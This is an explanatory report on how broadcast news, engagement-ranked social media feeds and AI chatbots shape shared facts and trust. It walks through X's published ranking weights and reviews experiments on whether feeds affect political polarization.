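# Social media feeds, AI chatbots and shared facts: the damage, the proposed repair and the risk of mass persuasion

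## From broadcast news to feeds and chatbots

Shared facts are things about public life that most people accept as true whatever their politics, such as who won an election, whether prices are rising, or what happened at a shooting that bystanders filmed. Hardly anyone can check such things alone, so people rely on intermediaries. For most of the twentieth century these were newspapers and broadcasters. Social media platforms were added later, followed by AI chatbots after the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For more than a decade, researchers and commentators have argued over whether social media eroded shared facts and made political opponents dislike each other more. Since early 2026, several writers have asked whether AI chatbots might repair some of that harm, while others worry that chatbots will add to it. Much of the research is American, and the usual point of comparison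 is mid-twentieth-century American television.

### Three newscasts

In the mid-1960s, 90% of the American television sets in use at the dinner hour were tuned to the NBC, CBS or ABC newscast. *Pro-social media*, an early 2026 essay by the journalist Matthews, takes this figure from the historian Charles Ponce de Leon, who got it from the ratings company Nielsen. The figure excludes sets that were off, so it doesn't show what share of all homes watched the news. An industry review that Marshall (2006) reposted on a blog gives both measures for 1969, the peak year of the evening newscasts. The three programmes together drew 85% of the sets in use (a share of 85) but only half of all homes with a television (a rating of 50).

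Regulators were partly responsible for the small number of networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had a limited number of frequencies, and it froze new television licences from 1948 to 1952. According to Ponce de Leon's *That's the Way It Is*, 80% of the markets that had television when the freeze began had only one or two licence holders. NBC and CBS signed up most of these licence holders, ABC struggled for much of the 1950s, and a fourth network, DuMont, closed in 1955. Licence holders also had to show at each renewal that some of their programmes served the public interest. The FCC's history of the medium, *Television*, reproduces an account by the former newsman Ted Koppel of why the networks ran news divisions that lost money or barely broke even. He thought they did so partly because they feared losing those licences and partly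 because it had not occurred to their executives that news could make a profit.

Matthews argues that with only three broadcasters competing, none gained much by standing out, and their programmes grew alike. They drew very large audiences at moments of crisis. According to the FCC history, 93% of American homes tuned in during President Kennedy's burial in 1963. By the end of that decade, two-thirds of Americans said television was the news medium they watched and believed most.

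The picture of the world that viewers shared left a lot out. Newscasts relied on official sources such as politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for large organisations. In a passage Matthews quotes, Ponce de Leon writes that this created the illusion that everyone important held views within a narrow range. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later the same remarks were acceptable, because the mood of the country had changed and news organisations had changed with it. Matthews mostly welcomes media that bring people closer to one view of reality, but he still calls the broadcast consensus limited and slanted. Agreement among viewers did not show that the news was accurate, and the same is true of agreement produced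 by any later technology.

### Cable, the internet and the feed

The common audience broke up well before social media could have had much effect on it. When the cable channel CNN began in 1980, the three newscasts still had a 75% audience share, though accounts differ on when the share first fell to that level, with dates from the early 1970s to 1980. The public broadcaster PBS put the share at 44% in the early 2000s, and by November 2005 it was 37%. The number of viewers fell from 53 million in November 1980 to 27 million in November 2005. The newsletter writer Robinson calculates a total of about 18.8 million from the 2026 ratings, in a population about 50% larger than in 1980.

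Viewers went first to cable and then, from the 1990s, to the internet, according to a case study from Columbia University. Pew Research Center (2004) also blamed the networks' owners for treating news as a purely economic matter and ceding television journalism to cable. Michael Delli Carpini, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Deseret News (2026) that a handful of professional news organisations can no longer hold the attention of most Americans, "for better or worse".

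By the time Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, the newscasts had lost more than half of their 1969 share. The audience had therefore broken up before feeds arrived, though feeds did change who, or what, selects the news.

A feed is the list of posts that a social media platform shows a user, in an order the platform chooses. Two neighbours who open Facebook at the same moment see different posts, whereas all readers of a newspaper see the same front page. In a chronological feed, posts from the accounts a user follows appear newest first, so the user determines what is in it by choosing which accounts to follow. In engagement-based ranking, software estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or linger on each post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates near the top. No editor picks the stories, and a false post that people want to share can rank as high as a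 true one unless the company takes steps to prevent it.

### Chatbots and the models behind them

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, lets people converse with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to continue almost any piece of writing in almost any voice by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, such as when it declines to answer, how blunt it is and how it handles a disputed question. Because the training text stops at some date, many chatbots also use retrieval, searching for pages and reading them before they answer. A wrong answer about the news can therefore come from the model itself or from the pages it found.

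A feed selects from posts that other people wrote, without the user having to ask for anything. A chatbot writes a new text in reply to a question. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question without added context will usually get much the same answer, which is the basis for the hope that chatbots can bring people back to common facts. The two technologies overlap, since users on X, formerly Twitter, ask the chatbot Grok to settle their arguments there. Many people also read LLM output without opening a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

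### News use and trust in 2026

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) is the widest current survey of news habits, with about 97,500 respondents in 48 countries and territories. For the first time, social media and video networks such as YouTube are the most widely used source of news, at 54%, ahead of television at 52% and news organisations' own sites and apps at 51%. The institute calls this a drift rather than a shift. Social and video networks took the lead largely because television has lost 13 percentage points since 2020 and news sites 12, while their own use for news has stayed broadly level.

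But people have come to depend more on these networks for news. They are the main source for 30% of respondents, up from 22% five years earlier, and the only source for 12%, twice the share in 2020. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, most users say they generally see news only when they are there for other reasons. Interest in news has fallen from 59% to 46% since 2021, so some of the people who now see news only in a feed have probably stopped looking for it anywhere.

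In the United States, 59% of adults get news from social media at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026). Facebook is a regular source of news for 40%, YouTube for 34%, Instagram for 23%, TikTok for 20% and X for only 10%, so a study that draws all its data from X covers a platform that few adults regularly use for news. But when they want to know more about a breaking story, 36% of Americans said they turn first to their preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media, according to Pew's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*, a poll from December 2025.

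Chatbot use is growing quickly overall but more slowly for news. A Pew survey conducted in February 2026 and published in June found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (on a slightly different question), and that 24% use them daily. Some 42% use them to search for information, but only 13% use them to get news. Across its 48 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 10% of respondents use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, with no growth in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites the companies' own counts of 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini.

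The news figures probably understate how much chatbots shape what people believe about public affairs, because someone who asks a chatbot what a tariff does, or whether a vaccine is safe, may well think of that as looking something up rather than getting news. But people who do use chatbots for news tend to follow it closely already. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", against 22% of all respondents. This group seems to use chatbots more to add to the news they already get than to replace a feed.

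Trust in news is low almost everywhere. Across the markets the Reuters Institute surveys, 37% of people say they trust news most of the time, down from 40% and the lowest since the series began in 2015. Part of the fall comes from the shift to social media, where only 22% trust the news they see. As people get more of their news there, overall trust can drop even if no outlet loses credibility. Trust in the best-known outlets has held up better than trust in news as a whole.

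Two other regular polls in the United States can be compared with this one. Saad (2026), *U.S. Media Trust*, and Fischer (2026), *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, report Gallup's results, and *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) reports Pew Research Center's. Levels of trust differ widely across the polls, and the direction of the latest change also differs.

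| Survey of US adults | What counts as trust | Year before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, early 2026 | trusting news most of the time | 30% | 25% |
| Gallup, September 2026, in Fischer | a great deal or a fair amount of trust in mass media | 28% | 33% |
| Pew Research Center, September 2026 | a lot of or some trust in information from national news organisations | 56% | 62% |

Wording explains most of the difference in level, since "some" trust is a low threshold. The difference in direction may be real, because more than half a year separates the first survey from the other two. Republicans account for the rise in Gallup's series, as their trust went from 8% to 22% while Democrats' trust slipped from 51% to 50%. Over the long run, trust has fallen. Between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the media when Gallup began asking in the 1970s, and 53% did by 1997, according to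 Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*. Both that drop and the first large loss of viewers happened before social media feeds existed.

### Reading the measurements

Most experiments on feeds focus more on how people feel about their political opponents than on trust in news. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. It differs from disagreement about policy, since two people can hold similar views on taxes and still detest each other's parties. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party at 75 and the other at 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

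Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers assign volunteers at random either to keep their usual feed or to use a different one for some weeks. At the end the average gap is 50 degrees among those who kept the old feed and 48 among those who switched, an effect of −2 degrees. To compare this with studies that used other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another on the scale. If the SD of the gap is 25 degrees, then

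−2 ÷ 25 = −0.08 SD.

If the gaps follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 47th percentile, or three places in a line of 100 people ordered by hostility. An effect of −0.5 SD would move the same person to about the 31st percentile. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small and 0.8 SD is large, but even a tiny change can matter across a whole electorate, and a large one may not matter if it fades within a week.

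Sample size also matters. With 1,000 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 2.2 degrees either way, so the researchers could not distinguish their −2 from no effect. With 10,000 in each group, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 degrees, which is small enough to make that distinction. A small study that finds no effect may have had too few people to detect one of this size.

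### The claims in dispute

The oldest of the three claims to be tested is that the way platforms choose and order posts in feeds damaged public debate by leaving people more hostile to their opponents, worse informed or less trusting. Audiences were splitting across more outlets and trust was falling decades before the first feed, so timing can't show whether the claim is true. Experiments that change only the feed are much better evidence.

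Some people claim that AI could repair some of the damage. In Kotran's version, people who turn to a chatbot instead of scrolling get information from better sources and less of it from the political fringe. This repair requires that chatbots give sound answers, that people believe them, and that the people who ask would otherwise have relied on a feed.

The last claim is that AI could make persuasion and manipulation worse. A system that can explain a fact at length to millions of people can argue for a falsehood in the same way, and whoever controls the system has some influence over which it does.

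## How a feed decides which posts to show

Whether feeds harmed public debate depends partly on which posts they put at the top, but most platforms keep their ranking systems secret. X has published large parts of its own, first in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and then in stages during 2026. Its "For You" feed, which users see by default, is therefore the best documented example of engagement-based ranking.

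### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

According to the guide that X (2026) publishes with its code, when someone opens the app, software fetches a record of what they recently liked, replied to and shared, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers recent posts from those accounts and searches the whole platform for others. For the wider search, a model turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

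For each post that remains, a second model predicts the chance of each possible reaction, from a like to a report. The software combines these predictions into a single score and sorts the posts by it. A last filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code as of August 2026, a few thousand posts go in, 50 come out of the sorting and 35 reach the screen. The sorting passes on extra posts because the last filter usually removes some.

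Twitter described a similar sequence in 2023 (Fortune, 2023). For someone who followed many accounts, about half of the candidate posts came from those accounts, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023). The rest came from accounts the person didn't follow, so the feed differed a lot from a chronological one even before any scoring.

### The formula

The score is a weighted sum:

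score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability that this user takes it)

A model estimates the probabilities from past behaviour, and they vary by user and post. The company chooses the weights according to how much it values each action.

Twitter published its weights in the spring of 2023, which no major platform had done before, according to Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, 12 for a click through to a profile and 75 for a reply that the post's author then responds to. ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023) adds the two large negative weights, −74 for negative feedback such as "not interested" and −369 for a report. Messing gives 27 rather than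 13.5 for a reply, probably because Twitter changed the file once within days of releasing it.

Comparing two posts about a new cycle lane shows what these weights do. One calmly explains where the lane will run, and people tend to like it and move on. The other calls everyone who opposes the lane an idiot, and people tend to argue with it. The weights below are Twitter's from 2023, but the probabilities are invented.

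| Predicted action | Weight | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Provocative post: probability | Provocative post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 2% | 0.0100 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.0100 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.2% | 0.0270 | 2% | 0.2700 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | 0.04% | 0.0300 | 0.4% | 0.3000 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.02% | −0.0148 | 0.2% | −0.1480 |
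| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.0037 | 0.01% | −0.0369 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0985** | | **0.4051** |

The provocative post scores about four times as high as the calm one, even though the user is five times as likely to like the calm post and ten times as likely to hide or report the provocative one. Nearly all of the provocative post's points come from the two kinds of reply. If its chance of negative feedback rose from 0.2% to a little over 0.6%, the calm post would score higher. A formula like this rewards provocation as long as enough of the people who dislike a post reply to it instead of hiding it.

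### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018, five years before Twitter published its weights, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that got friends and family talking, over posts that people only watched or read. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, Facebook gave a like one point, a reshare five and a substantial comment 30. It has since changed these values. When Twitter's weights came out, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist whom Messing quotes, remarked on how closely they resembled Facebook's.

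D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, interpret Facebook's change as both giving more weight to active engagement and tailoring each feed more closely to its reader. Because these happened together, it is hard to say which one caused whatever followed.

### The system X runs now

The 2023 ranker relied on hundreds of features, measures that engineers had designed by hand to describe users and posts. The code that X released in January 2026 replaces them with a transformer, the kind of neural network that LLMs are built on. X adapted it from the published code of Grok-1, an early version of the model behind the Grok chatbot. The transformer predicts what a user is likely to do next from the sequence of things they have engaged with. It processes each candidate post with the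 user's history but without the other candidates, so they don't affect the post's score.

X kept the weighted sum, but its January release named 15 predicted actions without giving their weights, the training data or the trained model (PPC Land, 2026). A May release added a small trained model that outsiders could run, but still left out the sum's weights. On 13 August, X published the weights it was using, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main ones.

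| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link to send it to someone | none listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Users soon divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X corrected this the next day in a note added to the code. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight, the predicted chance of a report would hardly affect the score.

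With the August weights, and no separate bonus for a reply that the author responds to, the calm cycle-lane post now ranks above the provocative one, by 0.059 to 0.010. But a 1% chance that the user quotes the provocative post, at a weight of 5, would bring it level again. If the user and author follow each other, X raises the weight on replies to an original post from 5 to 20, and the provocative post ranks higher, by 0.310 to 0.089. The 2026 formula therefore favours arguments less than the old one in some cases but not in others, and no single weight shows whether a whole feed will favour them.

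Since 2023, X has begun predicting how long a user will view a post. It gives each second a weight of 0.004, so ten seconds add 0.04, nearly as much as the calm post earned from its likes. Narayanan had warned about passive signals like this one. He was glad that Twitter's earlier list contained none, because people linger on things they would never choose to share.

X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it reduces the scores of an author's second and later posts, though never to less than 25% of their original value. It can also lift a new post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan cautioned that this didn't show how much the posts' reach increased, because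 a higher score leads to more engagement, which in turn changes later predictions.

These weights keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread the creator Mick posted in early December 2026, reports that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and that the weight for "not interested" was −55.72 after its fourth change since August.

Outsiders still lack the data on real users' behaviour from which the model learns its probabilities. X supplies synthetic data instead. Privacy is a good reason for this, but it means that nobody outside the company can work out from the code why a given kind of post does well. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argued in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that this makes the new system harder to inspect than the old one. Any political slant would now be in the trained model, which may have learned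 that anger draws replies without anyone writing a rule to that effect. He was describing a possibility, and wrote before X published the weights, but nothing in the later releases rules it out.

The published code may also differ from the code that runs. In July 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to release everything and invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Some caution is warranted because the regular updates he promised in 2023 never came, according to Social Media Today.

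### What the ranking favours

Researchers can get round the missing data by looking at what appears in people's feeds. The best known audit of this kind is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published by Milli, Carroll and colleagues in PNAS Nexus in 2025. In February 2023 the researchers had about 800 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the posts at the top of each person's ranked feed and those that a chronological feed would have shown. The users then rated both sets without being told which was which.

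Users judged that 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and that 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. They also said that the ranked feed's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Twitter's chronological feed was already fairly hostile, and ranking increased the shares of angry and hostile political posts by perhaps a fifth.

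Users who were asked about each post slightly preferred the posts that the ranking selected overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers re-sorted the posts by these stated preferences, anger, partisanship and hostility all fell. But the re-sorted feed also leaned towards posts that agreed with the reader's own politics, so a platform that gave people what they ask for might strengthen echo chambers, in which they hear mostly from their own side. Other rankings try to avoid this by rewarding posts that both sides rate well. The audit covers a system that X has since replaced, and it measured people's reactions just after they read the posts, not lasting changes in attitude.

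*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for the newer period, based on users' values instead of their politics. The researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, that psychologists use to describe what people care about. They then scored the posts in each user's For You feed and "Following" feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user has chosen. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts that matched them.

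Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* attributes the result to people engaging more with things they disagree with, and to the platform treating that engagement as interest. That fits the cycle-lane example well. The comparison also allows a simpler explanation. People follow accounts that share their values, so any feed that mixes in strangers will probably match those values less well, however it orders them. The team has also built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein accepts that this could echo the user's own tastes, a drawback that Milli and colleagues also found.

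### Creators and readers adjust

People who post for an audience study what makes a post rank higher. Within days of X releasing its code in January 2026, users were trading tips on how to get more reach (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Some of the tips relied on the 2023 weights because the new release contained none. Mick goes through every release with help from the chatbot Claude and tells followers what has changed.

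Most creators don't need to see the code to learn what the ranking rewards. They post, see what spreads and do more of it. In the internal Facebook documents, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative after the 2018 change, and blamed the new ranking. The party was reporting on its own behaviour and had an obvious interest in blaming Facebook. Still, it described a loop in which the ranking changes what people write, and the model then learns from reactions to the angrier posts.

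In November 2026 X introduced labels for posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. X says that a post labelled as reply bait gets no points for predicted replies. Mick found the labels in the code but found one switch missing from the public version, so outsiders can't confirm that the penalty is in force.

Readers can also drive a feedback loop, even if nobody changes what they write. D'Ignazi and colleagues modeled readers who arrive one at a time at a ranked list of news articles. Each reader and article has a political position from extreme left to extreme right. A reader's chance of clicking on an article depends on its rank and how well it suits their politics. After clicking, the reader may also "highlight" the article, which represents a like or a share.

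Two settings then determine how the list changes. The first, η, sets the reward for highlighting. A plain click adds 1 to an article's popularity and a highlighted click adds 1 + η, so at the highest setting, η = 100, one highlighted click counts as much as 101 plain clicks. The second, λ, controls personalisation. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same list, and at λ = 1 readers on the left, in the centre and on the right have separate lists, each shaped only by its own group.

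The researchers estimated how people behave from an experiment with human participants, which supported three assumptions: people click more on articles near the top, they prefer articles that suit their politics, and those with extreme views highlight more. Together, these behaviours are enough to start the loop. The reward counts highlights towards an article's popularity, so the favourite articles of the most committed readers rise to where more moderate readers on the same side see and click on them. In simulations of 250 artificial readers each, strong rewards and strong personalisation moved clicks towards the extremes and drove left and right further apart across a wide range of settings. A second experiment, in which people used a list that updated as they clicked, compared a neutral ranking with one that had both settings turned up, and found the same pattern.

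This study and the Stanford one measured different behaviour, which could explain why people here chose what they agreed with while those in the Stanford study engaged with what they disagreed with. Choosing an article from a list of news is closer to deciding what to read, whereas much of the engagement on X is replies to other people. A platform that rewards both kinds of behaviour could push readers towards the extremes of their own side while also showing them the most irritating posts from the other.

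The experiment tested the two settings only in combination, so the evidence on what each does alone comes from the simulations. It also recorded what people clicked on, not what they came to believe. Because the articles were fixed in advance, the model has no creators who learn to write for the ranking. If many creators behave as the Polish party said it did, the loop would be stronger on a real platform than in the model.

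## What feeds do to political attitudes: the experiments

In 2023, political posts in Twitter's ranked feed were angrier and more hostile than those in a chronological feed. That doesn't mean the ranked feed changed anyone's politics. Randomised experiments can test whether feeds change political attitudes.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest of these experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis, but Meta helped choose the questions. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

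The team made three separate changes to people's feeds, each for three months, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023). *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that gave some users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet there was no significant difference in affective polarization, disagreement over issues, knowledge of the campaign or turnout. The effects of seeing more untrustworthy posts and fewer uncivil ones may have partly cancelled out.

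Another experiment hid all reshared posts. According to Iyer, people then saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and showed signs of knowing less about recent events. Their attitudes did not measurably change.

The remaining experiment tested whether echo chambers make people more extreme. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The share of such posts fell from 54% to 36%. Less than half of the replacement posts came from the other side, and the rest came from politically mixed sources. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.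 Users were more likely than before to engage with the like-minded posts they did see.

Politics is a small part of what most people see on Facebook, which may be why so little changed. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed. The average participant saw only about one fewer uncivil post a day, out of more than 250 posts. Removing political ads for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect either, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

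### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook's ranking changed during these experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of all news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

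Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Suppose the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop, were in force throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the ranked feed would have had about 0.78 times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76), or 22% less instead of 41% less. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment.

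The journal Science, which had published the original paper, ran an editorial saying that the measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, had already criticised the timing, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). She said that Meta had some of its most aggressive protections in place before the election and that, by then, thousands of users had joined very large groups that would fill a chronological feed with problematic posts.

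These objections mean that the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained ranked feed, so its null result is weak evidence about what ranking does at other times. They don't show that Facebook's ordinary ranking changes attitudes.

### Paying people to leave

Other researchers have paid people to leave a platform, which tests the effect of everything on it, including friends, groups and news as well as ranking. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues did this with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users as part of the Meta project (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). They offered one group $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election and a control group $25 to do so for one week, so the study measured the effect of five extra weeks off the platform.

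Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.030 SD. Neither result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Disagreement over issues did not change significantly either, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD. The clearest political effect was lower participation, mainly because people who left posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions.

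Leaving Facebook also made people worse at recognising real news events, by 0.098 SD. It may have made them slightly better at spotting misinformation (fewer believed, for example, that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots), but the overall improvement, 0.042 SD, was not significant. Users seem to have learned some real news from Facebook, and some may also have come to believe falsehoods they saw there. The evidence that Facebook misinformed people on a large scale is weak. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* cites 2016 survey data showing no clear relation between Facebook use and political misperceptions among American adults.

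Smaller deactivation studies have found different effects on polarization. In 2018, researchers paid a random subset of 2,897 Americans to give up Facebook for about a month before the midterm elections, which reduced disagreement over issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving mattered less in 2020 because people hear about a presidential campaign from many other sources. In Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, people who left Facebook during the week of the Srebrenica genocide commemoration became more hostile to other ethnic groups. The researchers thought that people who stayed might have seen expressions of regret from those groups, while people who left talked mostly to members of their own group.

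Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, repeated the test with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election. Leaving Facebook had essentially no effect on hostility between parties, between ideological camps or towards citizens of African and Maghrebi background. When they pooled the American, Bosnian and French studies, the average effect on polarization was close to zero. People who left Facebook knew less about politics (by 0.09 SD) and felt slightly better (by 0.05 SD).

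All these studies cover only people willing to leave for the money on offer. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users in 2020, and fewer than 20,000 ended up in the main sample. That sample excluded anyone too attached to Facebook to give it up for $150, and Facebook may affect those people most.

### Switching X's ranking on

Almost all the Meta participants had used a ranked feed for years before the researchers took it away. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues also tested what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they paid active American users of X to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Users could already choose between the two feeds, and 24% of the participants had been using the chronological one before the study.

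Among those people, switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. About 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

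Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views among people who had been using it. Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

To find out why switching to the ranked feed had an effect but switching away from it did not, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It had 20% more conservative posts but only 3% more liberal ones. People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they went back to a chronological feed. If this explanation is right, the Meta experiments came too late, because the ranked feed had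 already influenced whom people followed.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than one would expect from a study this large. Only 1,206 participants began on the chronological feed, and the researchers had lists of followed accounts for 556 of them. Among those 556, 11.7% of those who switched feeds followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed, a difference of about ten people. The survey results are more reliable than the explanation for them because they come from all 1,206 participants.

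People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older and better educated than other users, and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

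These results come from X in 2023, a year before Musk endorsed Trump and well before X replaced its ranking system. Musk's ownership may not explain the conservative tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content.

### Moving only the hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's ranking in place and changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that re-sorted each person's feed as it loaded.

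An LLM checked each political post for eight things, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that expressed at least four. For the first three days the researchers changed nothing. For the next seven, they moved the flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added extra such posts, matched to the person's own politics, to other people's feeds. Each group had its own control group.

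People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a feeling thermometer, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but there was no significant difference in emotions in a survey the day after the experiment.

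The intervention did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reshared posts. A platform might therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing much business, though the study may have been too small to detect a loss that would matter to a company.

### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things, and most of them had little effect on affective polarization.

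| Experiment | Change | People | Length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | none detected |
| Allcott and colleagues | leaving Facebook | 19,857 | 5 extra weeks | −0.031 SD, not significant |
| Allcott and colleagues | leaving Instagram | 15,585 | 5 extra weeks | −0.030 SD, not significant |
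| Arceneaux and colleagues | leaving Facebook in France | 2,246 | about 3 weeks | close to zero |
| Gauthier and colleagues | switching X's ranking on | up to 1,206 | 7 weeks | −0.004 SD, not significant (combined with partisanship) |
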